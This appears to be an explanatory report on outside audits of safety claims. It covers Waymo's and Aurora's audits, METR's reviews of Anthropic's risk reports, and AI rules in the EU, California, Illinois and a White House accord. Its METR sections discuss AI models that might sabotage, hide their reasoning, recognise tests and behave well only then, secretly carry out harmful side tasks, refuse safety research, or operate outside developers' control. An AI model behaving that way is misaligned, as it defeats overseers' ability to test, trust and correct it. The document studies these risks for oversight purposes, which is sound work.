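In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims, identifying evidence and managing the process. They also used staff interviews and other checks to assess whether Waymo applied the policies consistently. They concluded that the programme fully followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and met the requirements of ISO 15026-2.

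TÜV SÜD separately audited Waymo's remote assistance, in which staff give a car extra information when it encounters something unusual. It observed operations for several days and found that these practices also agreed with industry guidance.

The safety case audit covered how Waymo manages its case. The audit's conclusion could be correct even if some of the evidence were weak, because a weak case can still meet ISO 15026-2.

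The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme founded in 2019, published the 21-page industry guide on 14 October (AVSC, 2025). Waymo announced the results of the audits only weeks later, and the audits had taken several months, so TÜV SÜD may have started work with a draft. In Waymo's (2024) announcement of an earlier TÜV SÜD review, Francesca Favarò, the company's head of safety best practices, who co-wrote both papers on the scoring scheme, said that Waymo had spent years "informing industry best practices". Companies that build these cars know a lot about how the cars fail, so their involvement may well improve the guidance. But if the auditor's standard and the company's method come from the same circle of people, the same problem may be missing from both.

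Waymo's announcement includes the auditors' favourable conclusions, but no scores or list of faults. A reader can't tell whether TÜV SÜD found nothing wrong or found many problems that Waymo then fixed. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) includes a question for regulators about whether a self-driving service has passed a safety case audit by competent, independent auditors. A regulator can't answer yes from the announcement alone, because it describes an audit of the programme, not of the evidence that the service is safe.

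### A closer look at a rival's case

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, let an outside firm examine the safety case itself. According to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, the engineering firm Edge Case spent three months reviewing the case's structure and a representative sample of its evidence. It judged the case "well-structured" and "actively maintained". Edge Case seems to have seen more of what matters than TÜV SÜD did, but its independence is more doubtful because Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora says he had no part in selecting the project or influencing the findings.

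Sampling is a reasonable way to judge the general quality of a large case, but it can easily miss one serious fault. Suppose a case cites 500 documents and the auditor picks 50 at random. If ten of the 500 are badly wrong, the auditor has about a 65% chance of picking at least one, but the chance falls to 10% if only one is wrong. An auditor might do better by also choosing some documents deliberately, starting with those that support claims about the most dangerous hazards.

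### Crash figures and school buses

Waymo has used its audit to answer critics. In February 2026, its chief safety officer cited the audit in written testimony to a US Senate committee, according to Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026). By then, federal agencies had opened investigations after a Waymo car hit a child near a school and others drove past school buses that were loading or unloading. An audit of how Waymo manages its safety case can't show whether its cars stop for school buses.

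The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has since compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It counted crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 of these per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

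This evidence measures results, which a score for paperwork can't. It is strong for the service as a whole but weaker for particular places and hazards. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count, and it might not fail a collision test. Favarò and colleagues treat obeying traffic law as a separate ability from avoiding collisions, so their scheme can include a claim about school buses. That claim would need its own evidence, such as how often the cars met a stopped bus and how often they waited.

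Even the IIHS study depends partly on Waymo's cooperation. The researchers decided for themselves which crashes in the federal reports were serious enough to count, and only 22% of 736 reports involving automated vehicles qualified. But they could calculate a crash rate only because Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Other companies don't have to disclose theirs, so outsiders can't easily check their safety claims this way.

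## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviewer

Waymo and Aurora let outside firms examine safety cases that the public can't read. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, publishes more of its argument. In its risk reports, it argues that its models are unlikely to help cause a catastrophe, and an outside reviewer, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), then says publicly whether it agrees. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do.

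Anthropic's internal reviewers read the full text of each report. METR also reads it, under a nondisclosure agreement, and can ask for internal documents. Everyone else gets a public version, from which Anthropic may have removed evidence. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Over that period METR gained much more access, but by the end it could tell the public much less of what it had seen.

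### A wrong answer on a checklist

Anthropic wrote the first report as practice. It released the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The top claim was that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Three property claims supported it:

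1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks.
2. It can't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

The public could read most of the evidence, such as test results and observations of the models in use. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold. Anthropic answered questions in writing and in calls.

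METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. One assumption was that Anthropic had shared everything it knew about the model that researchers would consider essential. METR didn't treat the answers as sufficient evidence, just as a financial auditor doesn't treat a manager's signed statement as sufficient. It asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers, and asked to interview employees who hadn't yet seen them so that it could compare their accounts with the company's.

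By the time it published, METR had managed only one such interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak test. For example, if half the employees with relevant knowledge would notice a particular false answer (an invented figure), one interview would have a 50% chance of exposing it, and five would have a 97% chance.

Asking for details was more productive. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and one checklist item covered whether training had rewarded or punished what they wrote there. A model trained that way might learn to leave out anything that looks bad, which would weaken the second property claim. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure had been negligible. METR asked for more information, which led the company to investigate. It found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the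 report. The people who filled in the checklist were wrong about their own company's training, but they don't seem to have been lying.

The public version had fairly small redactions, covering technical details such as how Anthropic filters its training data. Anthropic asked METR to judge their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR thought the redactions were reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred, so readers knew that the rest of the text was complete.

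Two of the redacted items mattered to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and the other described how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that the report's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1, but it based this partly on the redacted details, so the public has to take METR's word for it. METR itself could not directly verify the computation figures.

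METR agreed that the risk was low, and its review also influenced the published report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. But when METR announced the review, it said that it had needed to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the process.

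### Evidence that was never in the report

The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, made a similar top claim. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though METR was less comfortable with the argument this time. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, because the model might recognise a test and behave well during it. In its summary of the review, METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

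Anthropic redacted five passages, labelling four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR, which had read all five, thought that publishing them would do the company some harm and tell the public little about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. METR also made small corrections to two labels, noting that one "intellectual property" passage was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety passage also concerned the company's own security. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

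This sounds reassuring, but most of the private evidence wasn't in those five passages. METR had sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and the answers were never part of the report, so Anthropic had no need to redact them. Some of them changed METR's mind:

- Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR wanted to know why. Anthropic explained in private and METR dropped the issue, but the public doesn't know what the explanation was.
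- Anthropic had scanned its training exercises for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that people had then done a basic check of those. METR reduced the issue from significant to minor.
- Anthropic admitted to problems with an experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out a harmful side task. The model was probably worse at this than the report stated. METR worried a little less about the model, but a little more that other experiments in the report had faults nobody had caught.

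METR published the 4% figure and the admission about the experiment, which the public could not have learned from the report. But it did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each of these private answers in the report. The four tests for redactions apply only to text that a company writes and then removes. A company could avoid those tests by leaving awkward evidence out of the report, and the public version would show no redaction.

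### Sixteen answers to a staff survey

In another report, dated February 2026, Anthropic claimed that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. It argued that the model couldn't yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company's automated tests had become too easy to settle this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model had reached the threshold.

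Five had initially given a different answer. METR noted in its March review that three of them had thought the model could likely replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software, and two had thought it already could. Anthropic contacted all five and then counted them as saying no, explaining that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

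METR received the survey's questions and a summary of those follow-up conversations for its May review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey on several grounds.

**The answers were too coarse.** The most sceptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both tick it. Their answers can't distinguish a very low risk from a substantial one, and Anthropic was claiming that the risk was very low.

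**The wording suggested an answer.** The survey's title named the safety threshold it was meant to rule in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Employees also knew which answer would be convenient for the company.

Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk. METR worried that they might feel pressure to change their minds in a conversation with a colleague. The summaries gave METR no reason to think the pressure had been strong, but it saw only summaries. Even without any pressure, the follow-up could only reduce the number who said yes, because it would have missed any employees who misunderstood the question and wrongly answered no.

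**Sixteen people is a small sample.** If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had found a way to make the model do an entry-level job, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

METR had run experiments on how much AI speeds up programmers, and doubted that employees could accurately estimate AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical when people who had hardly used a new model guessed what it could do with better tools.

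Someone had to read the survey questions to find the weakness in the claim. Asking for a document would not have exposed it, because the survey answers are real documents that anyone at Anthropic could have produced on request.

METR also objected to the step from the survey to the conclusion. Even if no model could fully replace a researcher, AI might do all the programming and run all the experiments while people chose the direction. That could speed up AI research enormously and bring the same dangers. In Toulmin's terms, METR was challenging the warrant, and better survey data would not resolve that objection.

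### Did the private documents change the verdict?

METR published two versions of its May review, which differ because METR expected Anthropic to correct its own report. The updated version cites a nonpublic supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's tracking of its own pace of research, and the survey details. Anthropic shared the supplement on 6 March, before METR sent the company both versions on 27 April. The original version, which METR (2026) recommends to readers, also drew on private material.

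| | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Text reviewed | The report as it stood on 27 April | The same report with the corrections METR expected |
| Does the report adequately support its conclusion? | No | No |
| Is the conclusion right? | Yes, because of outside evidence | Yes, because of outside evidence |
| How Anthropic counted the survey answers | A significant issue | Dropped |
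| How Anthropic described the survey question | A minor issue | Dropped |

The counting issue came to light in the private correspondence, where Anthropic had told METR that one of the five employees it contacted never directly answered the question. The public report counted this person among those who said no. It would have been accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer. The other issue was that the survey question was about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, and the report left that word out, which made the result seem a little stronger than it was.

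METR's access exposed two errors in how Anthropic described its evidence, but it didn't change the verdict. METR thought the private information was meaningful evidence of a lower risk, but not enough to persuade it. Its own tests of the model did persuade it, along with the fact that people had been using Opus 4.6 for months and nobody had credibly reported that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion without this evidence.

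Members of the public could also observe the model's record, but only because the model was already on sale. An outsider in May was therefore not much worse placed than METR to answer the main question, since the decisive evidence was available outside Anthropic. The public has no such record for a model that a company uses internally and has not released.

### The August report in two versions

The public and private versions of Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, gave rather different impressions of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low,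 but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

METR calculated from the numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The public wording was true, but a reader who saw only that might have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and had no way to find out how close the figure was to 2.

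METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". This warning was very useful to the public because METR had also read the private version of the report, which it could not publish.

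### Eleven weeks inside the company

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's earlier reviews had criticised Anthropic's argument, but for this assessment METR built its own argument from the company's data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about 15 interviews.

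METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is a judgement by METR's staff. The statistical estimate behind it comes from an index of combined benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

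The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement in other kinds of work. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and called that figure very uncertain too.

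METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and did so at the top of the page. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that this table and notes elsewhere in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

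The blog thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| Question | What METR had | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are the models improving? | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | The estimate, its interval and the results of other analyses |
| How much of this is due to AI? | Interviews, staff surveys, headcount, records of code and AI use | A guess of about 80%, with part of the reasoning |
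| Will anything slow progress in the next year? | Detailed figures on computing power, data and research methods | That METR saw no major obstacle but isn't confident of this |

The redactions matter much more in some rows than in others. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 for the acceleration in the index, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The secret scores therefore raised the figure from 1.7 to 1.9, a small change given the estimate's wide interval. The last row matters more for safety because it bears on whether progress will speed up further, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. METR had changed its view of these obstacles several times as it received more detail. A reader who knows only the final view can't tell what changed it, or whether one more document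 might have changed it again.

METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. It therefore says that its report does not make the evidence transparent, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

Anthropic let METR discuss informal polls on the company's Slack (its internal messaging system), which resemble the May survey. Employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's. METR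 refused in November to accept employees' opinions as proof that AI could do a lot, just as it had refused in May to accept them as proof that AI could do little. This consistency is a reason to trust its reading of the documents nobody else can see.

### McCandlish's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied to the assessment the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement. McCandlish accepts that the company "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. But McCandlish argues that the details behind the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about. McCandlish calls this a trade-off and thinks Anthropic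 made the right choice, but says the company is still weighing the pros and cons.

The argument about the roadmap is serious. If a document explains how to double the speed of AI research, many people who fear fast progress would not want it on the internet. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its lead over competitors. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the redactions the safety argument alone would justify.

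Anthropic is very unlikely to have been hiding bad news, at least on the main point, since it let METR publish an alarming conclusion and McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings. But it isn't clear which news was bad for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Investors might welcome evidence that its models were improving twice as fast, while regulators might not.

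McCandlish's argument also applies only to publication, so it is no reason to stop a second reviewer from reading the same evidence in confidence and saying whether it agrees with METR. Since the evidence is ambiguous, a second opinion would be worth having, and competitors would learn nothing from it. The blog thezvi goes further and urges the US Congress to obtain the full report by subpoena.

Anthropic has made similar claims without any reviewer. To explain an earlier jump in its models' abilities, it said that the gains it could identify came from human researchers, not AI. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the company described its interviews with those researchers as its most direct evidence and also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Readers had only the company's statement about an artefact that nobody outside it had seen. With METR's assessment,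 at least someone outside the company has seen the artefacts and can say how uncertain they are.

### Why four companies could reveal more than one

METR made a very different statement about redactions in its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). From 16 February to 16 March that year, it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside their developers' control. The report states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions.

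The terms were not obviously more generous. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which nonpublic evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. Each company could therefore have kept much of that evidence from the public.

The subject probably explains most of the difference. METR could test the companies' models itself to find out what an AI agent can do and whether it might misbehave, and a competitor couldn't learn from the results how to build a better model. But to find out why Anthropic's research is speeding up, METR needed information a competitor would want about the company's methods, spending and plans. Burr and Leslie use the nature of a claim to decide whether it needs documents, but it also affects how much of those documents an author can make public, and some of the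 claims that most need evidence are about trade secrets.

### Who pays METR, and who can stop it publishing

KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it reviews. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its list of updates. It should therefore worry much less about losing a client than EY did at Wirecard. But METR does accept access to models and free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell use of their models. For the November assessment, it used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data.

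The access matters more to METR than the tokens, because an evaluator without access has little to publish. Experts in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. A reviewer might therefore soften its criticism to be invited back. METR's record is some evidence against this, because METR called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate in May and said in November that the company had understated its acceleration. Donors who fund research on the dangers of AI might also prefer alarming results, although METR has agreed each time that the risk from the models under review was low.

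Anthropic's power over publication has changed from one review to the next:

| Review | What Anthropic could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Check the text for confidential information | Changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue |
| May 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto publication | Changed nothing |
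| November 2026 assessment | Redact anything not already public | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic's veto matters even if the company never uses it, because the public sees only the reviews that Anthropic allowed, and METR knew while writing that the company could block its review. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if a review had never appeared. It also helped that METR said it wanted the company to have only the right to make redactions.

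METR seems to have achieved this by October 2026 for its newest arrangement with Anthropic, which is separate from the November assessment. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. Newer evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

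Those terms followed a dispute. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve full reports.

### What a reader can take from METR's word

METR's statements are most useful to the public when they report that a published sentence doesn't match the document behind it. For example, METR reported that one survey answer was missing and that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.97. Such findings take little judgement, and Anthropic could easily have disputed them if they were wrong. They also give the company a reason to word its next public report more carefully.

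METR's conclusions are weaker evidence when it has to interpret a large body of ambiguous evidence, as in November. The reader then has to trust both that Anthropic gave METR accurate data and that METR understood them. If a reader gives these probabilities of 0.95 and 0.8, and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.76. Publishing the evidence would let other experts correct METR's mistakes, which might raise the 0.8 to 0.9 and the total to about 0.86. It would not raise the 0.95, because those experts would be reading the same data from Anthropic.

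To check the data itself, METR needs sources that Anthropic doesn't control. It can run its own tests on the models, as it did before the May review, and ask employees in private whether the company's account is right. It held one such interview in 2025 and about 15 a year later, though these covered an agreed range of topics that left out the most sensitive ones. Neither method provides outside confirmation like the letter an auditor gets from a client's bank. If Anthropic gave METR a false figure for the computing power used in training, METR might notice that the figure didn't fit with others, but it has no independent record to compare it with.

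## Rules and proposals on what AI developers must show auditors

For each review, METR had to agree with Anthropic on what METR could read and publish. Governments and researchers have tried to settle such questions in advance by listing what a developer must document and who can see it. They differ widely in how far they accept a developer's claims without evidence.

To compare them, suppose a developer is about to release a new model and makes this claim:

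> The model gives no significant help with weapons.

"Weapons" here means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The developer has asked the model 1,000 questions about making them, and its graders judged every answer harmless. (The developer and its tests are invented.)

The meaning of the claim depends on the jurisdiction. In the EU, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people who want such weapons. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers expert-level help that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. It excludes information that is already available elsewhere in much the same form. A model that coaches a beginner through published chemistry might count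 as lowering a barrier in the EU, but in California the developer could argue that the chemistry was already public. The developer has to define "significant help" before anyone can decide which documents would support the claim.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply, but this is voluntary and they may show it in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those who sign the Code's safety and security chapter must normally give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. They can redact the report only if national security laws require it.

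For the weapons claim, the report must include:

- the reasons for judging the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all the relevant test results, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out.

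A bare statement is therefore not enough. The developer also can't omit these weapons, because they are one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

The random samples let the AI Office check the grading for itself, but five samples would probably miss rare mistakes. If the graders were wrong about 300 of the 1,000 answers, five samples would include at least one of the mistakes about 83% of the time. If they were wrong about only ten, the chance would be 5%, and ten dangerous answers could matter a great deal. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 300 it would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one of the ten mistakes.

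The developer must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for models similar to one already judged safe. The second applies if the developer searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic, since few people both understand these weapons and know how to test AI models. But a developer could also fail to find an evaluator because it offered unattractive terms, so the AI Office should ask what it offered.

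After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally can't delay an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days. This power to delay is much weaker than the veto Anthropic once held over METR's reviews.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin demanding information and access to models on 2 August 2026. TNW (2026), a technology news site, reports that a panel of 60 independent experts can also trigger an investigation by issuing an alert about a model. So the Commission, unlike the public, has the power to demand more information about the weapons claim.

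### When an older model's record is enough

A developer whose new model is a smaller, cheaper version of one it has already assessed can skip the outside tests for weapons if three conditions hold. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause this kind of harm, the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, and the developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. Small increases in ability are allowed if they don't materially add to the risk. The developer must justify in its Model Report that the model meets these conditions, but it need not give outside evaluators the usual free access for that risk after release.

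Comparing a new model's benchmark scores with an old model's is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, and it treats the old model's safety as well established. The warrant is that a model with the same or lower scores is no more dangerous. That inference is weak if the benchmark is too easy. Two models that both score 99% on a biology test may differ a lot in how well they can help someone in a laboratory.

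The older model may never have gone through the full assessment either. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues lets developers use a model for comparison if it was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, and if the developer knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. People similarly assumed the Nimrod aircraft was safe after 30 years of flying. The danger is smaller here because the new model can't be much more capable than the old one, which excludes most frontier models from the exemption. But if the old model no longer counts as safe, the exemption can continue for up to six months while the developer finds another model for comparison or does the full assessment.

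### California puts a penalty behind the claim

SB 53 requires much less evidence. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which can be none.

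The developer could therefore publish the weapons claim with a short summary of its 1,000 questions, without giving anyone the answers. If it redacts something from a published document, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

The public learns even less about models that a company only uses internally. Developers send summaries of their risk assessments of these models to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the final changes.

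The weapons claim is subject to a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that never tested its model might sincerely believe the claim, but would struggle to show that making it was reasonable. The law thus gives developers a reason to keep good evidence, even though they don't have to show it to anyone when they make the claim.

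The legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. The embarrassment of losing a case may deter companies more.

A vague claim is also hard to prove false. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The group's founder told Fortune that the law basically requires companies to adopt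 a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. A claim of "no significant help" would leave a developer similar room for argument.

Another problem, raised by a commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that a company may be safest saying nothing about catastrophic risk. The required summaries limit this, because a large developer must publish something about its assessments when it releases a model. But it could stop volunteering more in interviews and blog posts, where outsiders often learn the most.

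*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies verify what they claim. That verification is still limited, and the report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025) argues that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right for the weapons claim, since an outsider would rarely know that the graders had made mistakes.

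A summer 2025 draft of the bill required annual outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The final law has no such requirement. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

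Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). State officials will get the full report, and the public will get a redacted summary. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so they could confirm that the company ran the weapons tests it promised without judging whether those tests were good enough.

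TechNet, an industry group, objected that the Illinois bill would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). It probably will, but similar judgements are already made by the developer's staff, who have more to gain from a favourable answer. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

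### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives all the reports.

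Under dates the White House announced on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. They could still help expose missing controls, but they would have no agreed standard to judge the companies' controls against.

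Little is known about what the auditors will see. The accord's clause on auditors, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for them to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The clause gives them no right to particular documents, models or staff, and the December milestones that CNA lists don't add one. The accord also names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Companies could in principle meet their promises while giving auditors very different levels of access.

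The clause is about controls, so an auditor might find that the developer's filter for weapons questions runs all day and logs every alarm. That wouldn't show that the filter catches the dangerous questions, or that the model would be harmless without it.

| | What has to support the weapons claim | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Reasons, test results, random samples and usually outside tests | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
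| SB 53 | A summary of the assessment and its results | Everyone |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | A similar summary, and an audit of whether the company followed its framework | State officials see the full audit, the public a redacted summary |
| White House accord | An outside assessment of the company's controls | The board committee |

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's report is hard to use if the reader doesn't know how much of it relies on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. This table's conclusions about weapons are invented, but they follow the pattern of the paper's examples.

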